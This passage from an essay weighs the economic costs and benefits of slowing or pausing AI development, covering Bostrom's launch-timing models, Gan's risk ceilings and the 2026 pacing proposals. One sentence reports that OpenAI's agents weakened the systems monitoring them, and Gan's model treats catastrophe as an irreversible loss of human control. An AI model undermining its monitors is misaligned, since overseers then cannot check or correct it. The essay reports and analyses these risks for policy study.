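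Every year without a disaster is mild evidence that none is coming. Acemoglu and Lensman start from a 20 percent chance that the technology is dangerous and assume that, if it is, a disaster will occur after 20 years on average. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 8 percent, and after 40 years to about 3 percent. The best policy is therefore to start with the industries where a disaster would do the least damage and add the riskier ones later, at an increasing pace.

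In one example, the old technology grows by 2 percent a year, and half the industries that adopt the new one can't switch back. The best pace of adoption then takes about 40 years to complete if the new technology grows by 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 if it grows by 3.8 percent. Adoption should be slower for the better technology because the possible damage grows along with the benefits. Faster growth also makes the distant future count for more, so a few years' delay loses relatively little, while a disaster that can't be undone loses a great deal. This holds only where the harm would exceed what the technology produces. Where the possible harm is small, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

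The case for caution does not depend on the curvature of utility. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people care only about the average outcome, so even someone who rejects Jones's ceiling on utility has a reason to go slowly. Gans (2024) calls this a precautionary motive for delay, but also describes a downside. Research he cites found that patenting of medical implants fell by 35 percent after a possible extension of product liability law, so uncertainty about the rules can hold back useful inventions as well as dangerous ones.

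The model suits today's AI better than AGI. A school system or a bank can try a chatbot, and others can learn from its mistakes. If the danger were extinction, a single failure would leave nobody to learn from it, and limiting AI to the safest industries wouldn't help if the danger came from a system inside a laboratory. Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that people learn at the same speed however little they use the technology. If people learn mainly by using it, they learn less by waiting. A year without a disaster is also much weaker evidence of safety when the technology changes every few months.

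Their results on private firms carry over more easily. Firms ignore part of the damage, as they do in Pinter's model, so they adopt too soon, and industries may adopt in the wrong order. For example, a social media company might profit from AI that floods the internet with disinformation and adopt it early, even though the harm to democracy is large. One remedy is a tax that reflects the harm in each industry, but regulators would need to know a lot to set it. A cruder one is to ban the most dangerous uses until the technology has a better record and leave other industries alone. That would give people many of the gains from current AI without the largest risks, an option that the single gamble leaves out.

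### Is extinction worse than eight billion separate deaths?

In calculating all of his break-even risks, Jones treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certainty that 10 percent of people die. Each person faces the same chance of death in both cases, but most people would say the first is worse, because in the second the survivors go on to have children, finish long projects and remember the dead. Jones acknowledges this in his conclusion and says it could lower the break-even risks.

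*The Economics of p(doom)* gives an evolutionary reason for the difference. Having children insures a family or a species against individual deaths, but not against everyone dying together. Humans may therefore have evolved to fear shared risks more than separate ones of the same size. That would explain the intuition but not show that it is right. A stricter utilitarian could reply that a person's death is no worse for them when others die too, and that the loss of future people is a separate question, which Jones's discounting already partly settles.

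Suppose extinction involves an extra loss, on top of the individual deaths, equal to the value of the future without AI. In the one-time gamble with a γ of 2, the break-even risk for 10 percent growth then falls from 4.9 to 2.5 percent. If the death rate is also halved, it falls from 29 to 17 percent. If the extra loss is ten times the value of that future, the two break-even risks are 0.5 and 3.6 percent. The medical argument for accepting large risks depends heavily on the size of this extra loss, because it weighs the deaths of individuals against human extinction.

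It also isn't obvious that γ is the right number to use. Economists estimate it from how people save, invest and choose between jobs. *The Economics of p(doom)*, by Growiec and Prettner, points out that a person's willingness to have an uneven income may reveal little about how much extinction risk humanity should take, and calls the question "uncharted territory". Growiec and Prettner prefer a γ above 1, but they worry about who will choose. The decision may fall to a few political leaders and heads of AI companies, whose careers suggest an unusual tolerance for risk and who may feel that their rivals leave them no choice. A leader with nearly log utility would take a 35 percent chance of extinction for 10 percent growth, even if the people affected had a γ of 2 and would accept less than 5 percent.

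## What delay costs and what it buys

The break-even calculations treat advanced AI as a gamble that people either take or refuse, but people could also wait. Waiting gives researchers time to make AGI safer. Meanwhile people go on dying, and some of them might have lived much longer if AGI had arrived sooner.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, long known for his warnings about human extinction, makes a detailed case for keeping the wait short in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone alive now will eventually die unless medicine changes radically. His analysis takes a person-affecting view, counting only the interests of people who already exist. In 2003 he argued that even very long delays could be worthwhile if future generations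 also count.

### Launching now or never

People alive today have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom supposes that superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, who has about a 0.07 percent chance of dying each year. At that death rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching now raises life expectancy when

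(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true of any *x* below 97 percent. More generally, launching now is better than never launching if

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁) ÷ (*q*₁ × *m*₀)

where *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after AGI, and *q*₀ and *q*₁ measure how good a year of life is before and after. The table gives the highest risk at which launching still pays.

| Remaining life expectancy after AGI | Life as good as now | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
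|---|---|---|---|
| 60 years | 33% | 67% | 93% |
| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |

The threshold is still 90 percent even if the figure is 400 years instead of 1,400. It falls to 33 percent if AGI adds only 20 years to people's lives and doesn't improve them in any other way.

### How long to wait

Few people want to ban superintelligence forever, so a comparison between now and later is more useful. Bostrom assumes that safety research lowers the risk by a fixed percentage each year, while 2.5 percent of people die each year they wait. If *r* is the rate at which the risk falls (about 0.105 when it falls by 10 percent a year), the best time to launch is when the risk has come down to

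(*m*₀ − *m*₁) ÷ (*m*₀ + *r*)

The numerator is the extra chance of dying during a year without AGI. The denominator grows with the speed of safety research, so faster research makes it worth waiting for a lower risk. If the risk falls by 10 percent a year, people should launch AGI once it reaches about 19 percent. If the risk halves every year, they should wait until it is 3.4 percent. If it falls by only 1 percent a year, they should launch at 69 percent.

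Bostrom then adds three refinements, each on top of the last. Discounting future years by 3 percent a year lengthens the wait, since a life lasting centuries is then worth much less. Assuming life after AGI is twice as good shortens it again. Finally, people may value their thousandth year less than their fiftieth, which would make them somewhat more cautious.

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk | Basic model | With 3% discounting | And life twice as good | And later years worth less |
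|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20% | no wait | no wait | no wait | 4 days |
| 1% | 50% | no wait | 29 years | no wait | 4.4 years |
| 10% | 20% | 8 months | 2.6 years | no wait | 1.1 years |
| 10% | 50% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 50% | 20% | 2.6 years | 2.6 years | 1.9 years | 2.3 years |
| 50% | 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years | 3.6 years |

Most of these waits are under ten years. For someone who puts the risk at 5 percent, the median answer in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, waiting is not worthwhile in the basic model unless safety research progresses very quickly.

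The best wait also differs from person to person. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, the basic formula gives a wait of about four months for a person with 10 years to live and almost 13 years for a person with 60. Bostrom concludes that old, sick and poor people should generally want AGI sooner, and that a policy giving priority to the worst off would move faster. This assumes that the new medicine would reach them.

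Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can study a working AGI system. In one of his scenarios, AGI is 10 years away, and the risk falls by 5 percent a year until then. Once AGI exists, the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for about four months, then at 25 percent for a year, and more slowly after that. If the risk starts at 20 percent, the best plan, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to build AGI immediately and wait 1.3 years before deploying it.

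The plan depends heavily on the pause. By Bostrom's figures, rushing and then pausing lowers the risk at launch to about 10 percent, while rushing without the pause leaves it at 20 percent. Taking the full ten years and then pausing for four months lowers it to about 8 percent. Hurrying towards AGI is therefore a bad idea for anyone who can't count on a pause at the end. Bostrom says the front-runner's lead is only a few months, so a company that paused alone for 1.3 years would probably lose it.

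He also models safety tests, which let developers launch early if the results are good and wait if they are bad. In the scenario where AGI is five years away, tests lengthen the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lower the average risk at launch from 20 to 17 percent. The gain is modest because a system with a 20 percent chance of causing extinction still passes each test 80 percent of the time.

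### Why medicine matters more than GDP

Wealth has little effect on the threshold in Bostrom's rule compared with longer life. In Jones's utility formula with γ = 2, unlimited consumption makes a year of life only one sixth better. Including that improvement in Bostrom's rule raises the threshold from 97.1 to 97.6 percent. If AGI brought infinite wealth but no extra years, the threshold would be 14 percent. Jones found the same pattern when he added lower mortality to his own model.

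Bostrom's assumption that life becomes two or ten times as good must therefore rely on better health, deeper happiness or something else that money can't buy under Jones's formula. These improvements matter a lot if AGI adds only 20 years to people's lives, but very little if it adds 1,360.

The case for haste therefore depends mainly on the claim that AGI would greatly extend lives and that nothing else would do so soon. Better medicine without AGI, including any that comes from current AI, would weaken that case. The next table uses Bostrom's basic formula, with the risk falling by 10 percent a year, and changes only the death rate before AGI.

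| Death rate without AGI | Remaining life expectancy | Risk at which to launch | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 40 years | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| A tenth lower | 44 years | 17% | 1.5 years | 10.2 years |
| Halved | 80 years | 10% | 6.6 years | 15.3 years |

If the death rate fell by half, the best wait at a starting risk of 20 percent would be about ten times as long. But at any risk below 94 percent, launching now would still be better than never launching. Medical progress without AGI is therefore mostly a reason to wait longer, and hardly a reason to give up on AGI.

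Bostrom accepts this point. He says that if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90 percent within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years to launch AGI. But he doubts that near-AGI systems would cut death rates quickly, because new treatments need long trials and then have to reach billions of people. He thinks death rates around that time are more likely to rise suddenly than to fall suddenly, perhaps because of new bioweapons or a major war.

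His doubts are reasonable. The Swedish breast-screening results are impressive, but it would take many advances of that size to cut deaths from all causes by a tenth. Still, in his main tables he assumes no medical progress without AGI. He models eight scenarios for the pace of safety research but gives no probability to a breakthrough in ageing research without AGI, even though he says one could push the best date back considerably.

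### Objections and Bostrom's replies

In a footnote, Bostrom says that the risk in his rule could also stand for the expected fraction of people whom the launch kills. A critic pointed out that the rule would then favour a launch that was certain to kill 97 percent of humanity but gave the remaining 3 percent 1,400 years each, because average life expectancy would rise from 40 to 42 years. Most people would regard that launch as monstrous. Anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should still prefer it to a 97 percent chance that everybody dies, because the survivors could have children.

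Bostrom replied that 97 percent is only the risk below which launching raises life expectancy in a model that leaves out much of what matters, and that he never called it acceptable. He added that killing a random group of people may be wrong in a way that letting technology advance is not, even if the outcomes are equally good.

He is right about the simple model, but launching at very high risk is also optimal in his more elaborate ones. In the version with all three refinements, if the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 1 percent a year, the best time to launch is when it reaches 48 percent. The difference between killing people and letting technology advance would also matter more if AGI arrived without anyone launching it. But a company that launches a system it thinks has a 50 percent chance of killing everyone is imposing that risk on people who haven't agreed to it.

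The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström is mainly concerned with consent. In *Full speed ahead!*, he says that building superintelligence should require agreement from at least a solid majority of the world's population, and that Bostrom never mentions consent. He suspects that most people wouldn't accept even a 1 percent risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. He also calls the sentence limiting Bostrom's analysis to existing people a "deniability clause" because, he says, it lets Bostrom disown the reckless conclusions that others may draw.

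When someone made a similar complaint in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom answered that a surgical patient makes the final decision but still benefits from an analysis of the risks. He added that one can work out the consequences for various interests whoever ought to decide. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't address the lack of consent, because a patient can refuse an operation and nobody can opt out of a global launch.

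How much people would value extra centuries is also uncertain. Bostrom's estimate of how quickly additional years lose value comes from health economists, whose subjects were thinking about ordinary lifespans. He rejects the idea that a life is more or less complete at 70, citing a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study shows that very old people want to go on living, but it offers little evidence about whether a 30-year-old would risk the next 50 years for a chance of 1,400.

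People also want their children to live well and humanity to survive. Bostrom argues that concern for relatives roughly cancels out, because grandparents who love their grandchildren have a reason to prefer a later launch, while young people who love their parents have a reason to prefer an earlier one. He concedes that his calculation leaves out the wish for humanity to survive, which would need a separate analysis. Including it could change the answer a lot. With a starting risk of 20 percent that falls by 10 percent a year, the best wait would increase from eight months to about seven years if each person cared as much about humanity's survival as about having 1,400 years of life.

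Another participant in the discussion argued that if earlier generations had reasoned like this, they would have gambled everything on slim chances of immortality, and humanity might not have lasted until now. Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth. He thinks it "may be a component in a more plausible complex view", and that it's useful to work out what each component implies before combining them. The paper also says that its analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

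Bostrom also notes that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everybody, and suggests that people could therefore accept an even higher risk of misalignment, possibly up to 100 percent. But that follows only if the survivors' lives would be good. His rule counts every year after a launch as worth living, so it can't represent a future in which people live under the control of AI, or of a few people who own it, and wish they had died.

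### What a regulator could promise

All of these waits depend on how fast safety research lowers the risk, which nobody has measured. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, studies what a regulator can guarantee without knowing that rate. Gan considers two promises that advocates of slower development tend to make. One is a ceiling on the monthly chance of catastrophe, defined as an irreversible loss of human control over AI. The other is a deadline by which each new level of capability must arrive, so that a rival country can't take the lead.

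In Gan's model, an AI lab divides its computing power among customers, research on stronger models, and safety research. At full speed the shares are 45, 50 and 5 percent, and total computing power doubles every six months. The danger at any time is

monthly hazard = (danger of having the current model + danger of advancing to a stronger one) × *e*^(−*S*)

where *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding about 0.69 to *S* halves the danger of every later model. Without any new safety knowledge, slower development mostly means that dangerous models are around for longer.

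The numbers come from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, and Gan treats them as judgments rather than estimates. At full speed, going from AI that automates software engineering to AI that beats top experts at nearly everything would take 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe along the way. A rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped, so development may take at most 30 months. The ceiling is about 1.6 percent a month for each of three companies.

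The final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as that ceiling allows, so the lab would have to halve the danger almost six times. Even if it put all its computing power into safety, the lab would need about 2.9 months for each halving, or 17 months in total. If safety research were only half as productive as Gan assumes, the lab would need more than the 30 months available and could not keep both promises under any rule.

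In Gan's solution, the lab does safety research first and develops stronger models afterwards. After a year, the lab has four times as much computing power, so it can follow its original development schedule with 12.5 percent of its computers instead of 50 percent. Customers bear most of the cost of the delay, which Gan measures as the value of the AI services they lose.

| Policy | Chance of catastrophe | Customer value lost over five years | Over two years |
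|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 75% | none | none |
| 12 months of safety research, then all spare computing on safety | 2% (8% if safety research is 31% less productive) | 13% | all of it |
| 7.5 months of safety research, then some computing for customers | 8% | 4.1% | about half |

These are very good terms if the assumptions are right. The most doubtful assumption is that computing power keeps doubling while labs release little or nothing to customers. For labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic, 30 months without sales would probably end the growth the plan depends on. The plan also assumes that safety lessons from early models carry over to much stronger ones. If half of that knowledge became useless, the more cautious policy in the table would work only if safety research were more productive than Gan assumes. The ceiling also requires measuring a company's risk to within a percentage point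 or so a month, and METR's doubts about Anthropic's risk report suggest that nobody can do this yet.

Gan's results support Bostrom's claim that delay is worth little unless safety researchers make use of it. When safety research achieves nothing in Gan's model, reserving most computing for customers and safety raises the chance of catastrophe by 5 percentage points, because the lab spends longer at each dangerous stage. Making researchers use older AI systems raises it by 17 points.

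The two disagree more about when to pause. Bostrom would pause after AGI exists, while Gan usually finds it best to pause at the start. Starting more than nine months later is better only if stronger models make safety research three times as productive and half of the early knowledge fades. Even then, the later pause cuts the risk by 48 points instead of 45. They disagree mainly because Bostrom puts all the danger at the launch, while in Gan's model an AI can cause a catastrophe during development. OpenAI's agents have already weakened the systems that monitored them inside the company, so models of a pause should include danger before release.

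### Delaying AGI is different from delaying current AI

"Slowing AI" can refer to different policies. If a lab postpones its next, much stronger model, everyone can still use the existing ones. American users would keep the roughly $183 billion a year of benefit that the Stanford researchers estimated, and radiologists would keep their screening software. Productivity could also keep rising, since in most occupations that use AI, fewer than half of workers have adopted it. The main loss is that further improvements, and any medicines made by AGI, would arrive later.

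A pause on developing stronger models could help customers at first. One option from the AI Futures Project is to stop improving the best models for a while and devote all computing power to serving customers. In Gan's model, the value of AI services rises with the square root of the computing power used to provide them, so raising customers' share from 45 to 100 percent would immediately increase that value by about 49 percent. Customers would be worse off only later, when they would otherwise have had better models.

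Delaying the use of existing AI has nearly the opposite effect to limiting training. If a regulator takes an extra year to approve software that helps hospitals detect cancer, patients lose a year of benefit, and the risk from AGI hardly changes. The delay may still be right if the software makes dangerous mistakes or the model is good at hacking, but the reason would be the harm this product could do. A limit on training wouldn't take today's AI away from patients, so the help they get from it isn't a reason to oppose the limit. People who worry about extinction shouldn't count every obstacle to a hospital chatbot as progress.

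Some policies affect both today's AI and the development of AGI. Bostrom mentions chip export restrictions, taxes on data centres and laws that make it harder to lay off workers, all of which could slow AGI even when governments adopt them for other reasons. A data-centre tax, for example, raises costs for hospitals that use AI as well as for the labs that develop it. Restricting sales of current AI would also slow AGI, but inefficiently, because customers would lose all the benefit of the products they couldn't buy, while only part of the lost revenue would have gone into stronger models.

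### The pacing proposals of 2026

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Building these tools would sacrifice almost no near-term value, because they don't slow anyone down until governments use them. They could still be valuable. According to Bostrom, one way a pause can backfire is that some countries sign an agreement and then cheat, and governments would have less reason to cheat if they could check on one another.

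In a September essay, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis backed him. According to Gan, Amodei hoped to gain a year or two for alignment research and testing. He opposes a general pause, but in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he proposed legislation with compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the labs and government power to block risky training. A lab would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

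The wait limits how labs use a new model in their own research, so customers would lose little at first. Its cost depends on how long it delays later gains. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario for 2030, AI adds 32 percent to GDP, or about $9.7 trillion in a $30 trillion economy. If a 90-day wait delayed all the gains by 90 days, Americans would have lost about $2.4 trillion by the end of 2030, or roughly $7,000 each. At $10 million per life, the wait would be worth that loss if it lowered the risk of extinction by 0.07 percentage points. In their substantial scenario, a reduction of 0.02 points would be enough.

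The possible loss of life is larger. In Bostrom's basic model, an average person has about a 0.6 percent chance of dying during a 90-day wait and so missing the 1,400 years. If the risk from AGI is 20 percent and safety research cuts it by 70 percent a year, the rate he expects soon after AGI exists, the wait lowers the risk to about 15 percent and is clearly worthwhile. If research cuts the risk by only 10 percent a year, the wait lowers it to 19.5 percent and roughly breaks even. Both results assume a person who cares only about living longer and expects AGI to transform medicine as soon as it launches. Anyone who is less confident about the medicine, or who cares more about humanity's survival, should find the wait easier to justify.

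| Proposal | Near-term value it gives up | What it could buy |
|---|---|---|
| Open letter of July 2026 | almost none until governments use the tools | the ability to slow down together and check compliance |
| Amodei's 60 to 90 days | little for customers at first; later models arrive somewhat later | time to study each much stronger model before it helps build another |
| A year's delay to all new capabilities | about four times the cost of 90 days; existing models stay in use | a large fall in risk if safety research is productive, little if it isn't |
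| A year of computing spent only on safety, in Gan's most cautious plan | all AI services for 30 months | a fall in risk from 75 to between 2 and 8 percent, if his assumptions hold |

By the AI Futures Project estimates that Gan uses, the leading country is only four to eight months ahead of the next one, and the rival would need a year to catch up if the leader stood still. Four 90-day waits would use up that year. Bostrom warns that a pause can shift work to less careful developers or to the military. It can also let chips and better methods accumulate, making progress faster and more dangerous when the pause ends. A short wait that expires automatically carries less of this danger than an open-ended ban, but a law that bound only American companies could still give others time to catch up.

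David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Regulatory capture is when an industry shapes regulation to serve its own interests, often at the expense of smaller competitors. The charge is plausible for the compulsory assessments and outside testing, which a company with $100 million in revenue would find much harder to afford than Anthropic would. It is weaker for the wait, which would mostly constrain the few labs that have a much stronger model to wait for. Support from several rival chief executives doesn't settle the matter, because leading companies would welcome both rules that kept newcomers out and rules that let all of them slow down without losing ground to one another. Lawmakers could make capture less likely by applying the requirements only above a high level of computing power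 or capability, and by exempting firms that only use existing models.

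## How the comparison changes when future generations count

The main harm of Amodei's proposed 90-day wait was that some people alive today would die before new medicine reached them. That calculation left out everyone who hasn't been born yet. The impersonal view counts possible future people too. On that view, delay is worse because fewer people get to live in a better world, and extinction is worse because it would prevent every later life. The harm from extinction grows far more than the harm from delay.

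### Why a very long delay can be worthwhile

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how many potential lives humanity would lose by delaying settlement of the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours. The supercluster contains about 10 trillion stars. If each could support 10 billion people, every century of delay would lose about 10^23 potential lives, or more than 10 trillion a second.

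This looks like an overwhelming argument for haste, but extinction would lose all of those lives and not just a few seconds' worth. Suppose that a settled civilisation would last a billion years, each as good as the next. Then

break-even delay = cut in existential risk × length of the future = 0.01 × 1 billion years = 10 million years.

Lowering the risk by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of 10 million years. Bostrom concluded that utilitarians, who want to maximise total wellbeing, should put safety far ahead of speed.

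The number of people alive each year cancels out of the formula because it multiplies both sides, so the argument doesn't depend on people settling other galaxies. If people stayed on Earth for a million years, about as long as a typical species lasts, lowering the risk by one percentage point would still be worth a delay of 10,000 years. A 90-day wait would break even if it lowered the risk by 1 in 4 million. In Bostrom's 2026 model, the same wait had to lower the risk by about half a percentage point to break even, which is 20,000 times as much.

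A delay that makes nobody safer is a loss under the formula, as it is on any other view, and a permanent ban would give up the long-run benefits that the delay was supposed to protect.

### Why Bostrom's two answers differ

Bostrom's 2026 analysis, in which the best wait is usually under ten years, differs from his 2003 analysis mainly in whose interests count. It takes the person-affecting view, on which extinction harms the people it kills but not the people who are never born.

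This view protects future people who would be born whatever we do, but Bostrom explains in a footnote to the 2003 paper that there are hardly any. A policy large enough to affect the future also changes who has children together and when, so different people come into existence. Almost everyone alive in 2200 will be someone who would not have been born under a different policy, so in practice the view protects only people alive now.

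The 2003 paper included a short person-affecting analysis, which counts only people who already exist. If none of them will benefit from radically longer lives, extinction would take about 40 years of life from each. Bostrom called preventing extinction "very important but not completely dominating", roughly on a par with fighting poverty and disease. If some people alive today might live for centuries, they have a strong reason to want technology sooner. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* works out this case in detail. Its argument for haste requires both that only existing people count and that AGI would greatly lengthen their lives.

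Bostrom had planned to include an impersonal analysis in the 2026 paper. In his preface to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says that he set it aside to save space and that it "might never get done".

Someone who is unsure which view is right can't simply average them, because future people could vastly outnumber the living. If 8 billion people lived on Earth at a time for a million years, and each lived for 80, there would be 100 trillion future people. Even if each counted only 1 percent as much as a living person, together they would have 125 times the weight of everyone alive. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom suggests treating the person-affecting view as a caucus in a "moral parliament", where each view gets a limited number of votes, however many people it counts.

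### When a head start lasts

A one-time economic gain lets people reach each later level of income sooner. If AI makes an economy 1.6 percent larger and the economy would have grown by 2 percent a year anyway, they reach it about ten months earlier. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, Ord asks what such a head start is worth if human history must end someday.

The value of a one-year head start depends on what ends humanity. If the cause is external, such as an asteroid, the head start replaces a year at today's quality of life with an extra year at the final quality. But progress itself might end humanity, for example through a technology that kills everyone soon after somebody invents it. The end then also comes a year sooner, so humanity has the same history with one year missing. Ord compares this to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps getting better.

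If the end date is fixed: gain = (value of a final year − value of a year now) × head start

If the end date moves too: loss = value of a year now × head start

If a final year is ten times as good as a year now, a one-year head start gains the value of nine current years if the end date is fixed, and loses the value of one if the end also comes a year sooner. The head start is therefore worth having if there is more than a 10 percent chance that the end date is fixed. Ord considers this a promising way to save the case for progress, but it depends on life becoming much better. In Jones's utility formula with γ = 2, even unlimited consumption makes a year only one sixth better, and the required chance rises to 86 percent. Better health, deeper happiness or a larger population would lower it.

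The fossil record suggests that natural disasters pose an extinction risk of less than 1 in 1,000 per century, and Ord notes that progress seems to be adding larger risks of our own making. He doesn't say which kind of ending is more likely, and he stresses that he isn't arguing against progress. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument for growth rests on a middle case, in which a head start gets the world through existing dangers faster. This case is less reassuring about AGI, because a head start means building it sooner without making it safer to build.

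The 2030 gains in Korinek and colleagues' scenarios can be converted into head starts, and then into the extinction risk that would cancel them.

| Gain in GDP by 2030 | Head start at 2% growth | Break-even risk, Jones's method with ordinary discounting | Break-even risk, million-year future |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6% (modest) | 10 months | 0.12% | less than 1 in a million |
| 8.3% (substantial) | 4 years | 0.6% | 4 in a million |
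| 32.4% (extreme) | 14 years | 1.8% | 14 in a million |

The assumptions in the last column favor the economic gains, because they include a fixed end date and treat higher GDP as if science, law and morality had advanced too. Even so, increasing GDP by a third would justify accepting only about a 1-in-70,000 chance of extinction.

Some early gains could last much longer than a head start, but Ord argues in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* that an improvement is permanent only if it wouldn't have happened later anyway. People invented farming independently in at least five parts of the world, so the first farmers probably only made it happen sooner. The same goes for most medical advances. A vaccine that arrives ten years early saves lives, which is reason enough to want it, but people in 2300 would have had it either way.

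Institutions and the distribution of power are better candidates. If gradual disempowerment proved permanent, rules that prevented it could matter for as long as humanity lasts. In Ord's framework, making every future year 1 percent better is worth as much as multiplying humanity's chance of survival by 1.01. A reform with a 1-in-1,000 chance of making every future year 1 percent better would be worth about as much as a ten-year head start in a million-year future.

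Ord also suggests advancing some kinds of progress before others. For example, ways to detect deception in AI models, or to check whether countries are keeping an agreement, could come before larger training runs. He points out that if faster progress is bad overall but some parts of it are good, the remaining parts must be worse than the average. GDP doesn't show this difference because it adds all the parts together.

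### Compounding growth as a long-run good

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, thinks growth itself deserves this kind of weight. In his 2018 book *Stubborn Attachments*, he argues that societies should aim for the highest sustainable growth in a broad measure of wealth, which includes leisure and the environment, as long as they respect basic human rights. He gives the distant future a great deal of weight, so small differences in growth rates matter because they compound. An economy growing 2 percent a year is 52 times larger after 200 years. With the extra half point that most people in Karger and colleagues' survey expected from AI, it would be 140 times larger.

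This argument applies to growth effects, not level effects, and even a growth effect can't compound forever. At 2 percent a year for 10,000 years, the economy would grow by a factor of about 10^86, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. If growth stops when the economy is a thousand times its present size, it reaches that limit in about 350 years at 2 percent and 280 years at 2.5 percent. The extra half point gets it there 70 years sooner, which in a million-year future is worth at most a 70-in-a-million change in the chance of survival. Cowen's argument is therefore strongest over the next few centuries, when the difference between an economy 52 times its present size and one 140 times its present size, after 200 years at the two rates, would mean a lot to the people living then.

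Cowen also requires growth to be sustainable, so growth that makes collapse more likely fails his test. A related argument is that societies need steady growth to stay stable. Ord finds this plausible but notes that it might justify speeding up an economy that grows at 2 percent and slowing down one that grows at 5. If growth also brings the end closer, the argument shows at most that we still need growth to avoid collapse.

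### How much depends on the discount rate

Many economists would object to this argument even over periods shorter than a million years, because they discount the future. Discounting money is uncontroversial, since an extra dollar is worth less to people who are richer. The dispute is about pure time preference, which means giving wellbeing less weight only because it comes later.

The discount rate changes the answer more than any other assumption in this debate. Discounting future welfare at a pure rate of 1 percent a year makes an endless future like the present worth only 100 years of the present. The one-percentage-point cut in risk that justified a 10-million-year delay without discounting then justifies a delay of only one year.

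Ord rejects pure time preference, which discounts benefits only because they come later, as do most moral philosophers. In experiments, people are roughly indifferent about when a benefit reaches someone else, such as a member of a future generation. Few people would accept that one death today matters more than 20,000 deaths in a thousand years, as a rate of 1 percent implies. A better reason to discount is that humanity may not survive to enjoy later benefits. But policy can change the chance of survival, so it makes more sense to model that risk directly than to include it in a fixed rate.

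Jones tested a lower discount rate in his model of a one-time gamble and got two very different results for the highest extinction risk worth taking to get an AI that delivers infinite consumption.

| Utility curvature (γ) | Ordinary discounting | Low discounting | Ordinary, death rate halved | Low, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.1% | 3.1% | 30% | 91% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 0.9% | 27% | 91% |

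Caring more about the future makes people more cautious if AI brings only wealth, and the extinction risk they will accept falls to zero as the discount rate does. But if AI also halves the death rate, caring more about the future leads them to accept a 91 percent chance of extinction.

This is because Jones holds the birth rate constant. His effective discount rate is the rate of impatience minus the birth rate plus the death rate. In the low-discounting case this is 0.55 percent without AI and 0.05 percent with it, so the future is worth roughly 180 years without AI and 2,000 years with it. With half the death rate and the same birth rate, the population grows half a percentage point a year faster, permanently, and after 1,000 years it is about 150 times larger than it would be without AI. Most of the 91 percent comes from these extra people rather than from longer lives.

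Jones answers this concern with another example, in which the same number of people are born each year and AI doubles how long they live. With no discounting, this still justifies a 50 percent risk of extinction. But the example assumes that medicine would never double lifespans without AI. If medicine would do so in 200 years anyway, AI only brings the gain forward, and in a million-year future the acceptable risk drops from 50 percent to about 0.01 percent. So when future generations count, whether AGI is the only way to get the medicine matters more than how good the medicine would be.

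### The case for strong longtermism

Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time. *The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2019) defends the stronger claim that in a wide class of decisions, the best option is one whose effects on the very long-run future are best, even allowing for uncertainty about those effects. Longtermists reason that far more people may live in the future than live now, that their lives matter as much as ours, and that we can predictably affect how their lives go. If so, even a small improvement in humanity's prospects can outweigh a large benefit today.

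That is a claim about which outcomes are better, and people might still have no duty to bring them about. In *The moral case for long-term thinking*, MacAskill, Greaves and Thornley (2021) argue that people do have this duty, because the benefits are large and the personal sacrifices are comparatively small. Their examples include reducing extinction risk, preventing climate change, guiding AI development and investing money for later use.

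The claim that we can predictably affect the far future is the hardest to defend, because most effects fade or would have happened anyway. Extinction is the standard exception because it could happen in our time, people could prevent it, and nobody could reverse it. An AGI disaster might have the same features without killing anyone, if it left people permanently powerless.

The conclusion may apply to fewer decisions than it seems to. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney (2023) observe that the standard case for longtermism concerns a small set of risks and a small set of choices. A foundation with $100 million to give away or a government deciding whether to allow a training run might face one of those choices, but a hospital choosing software for its appointment letters almost certainly does not.

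### Does the danger ever end?

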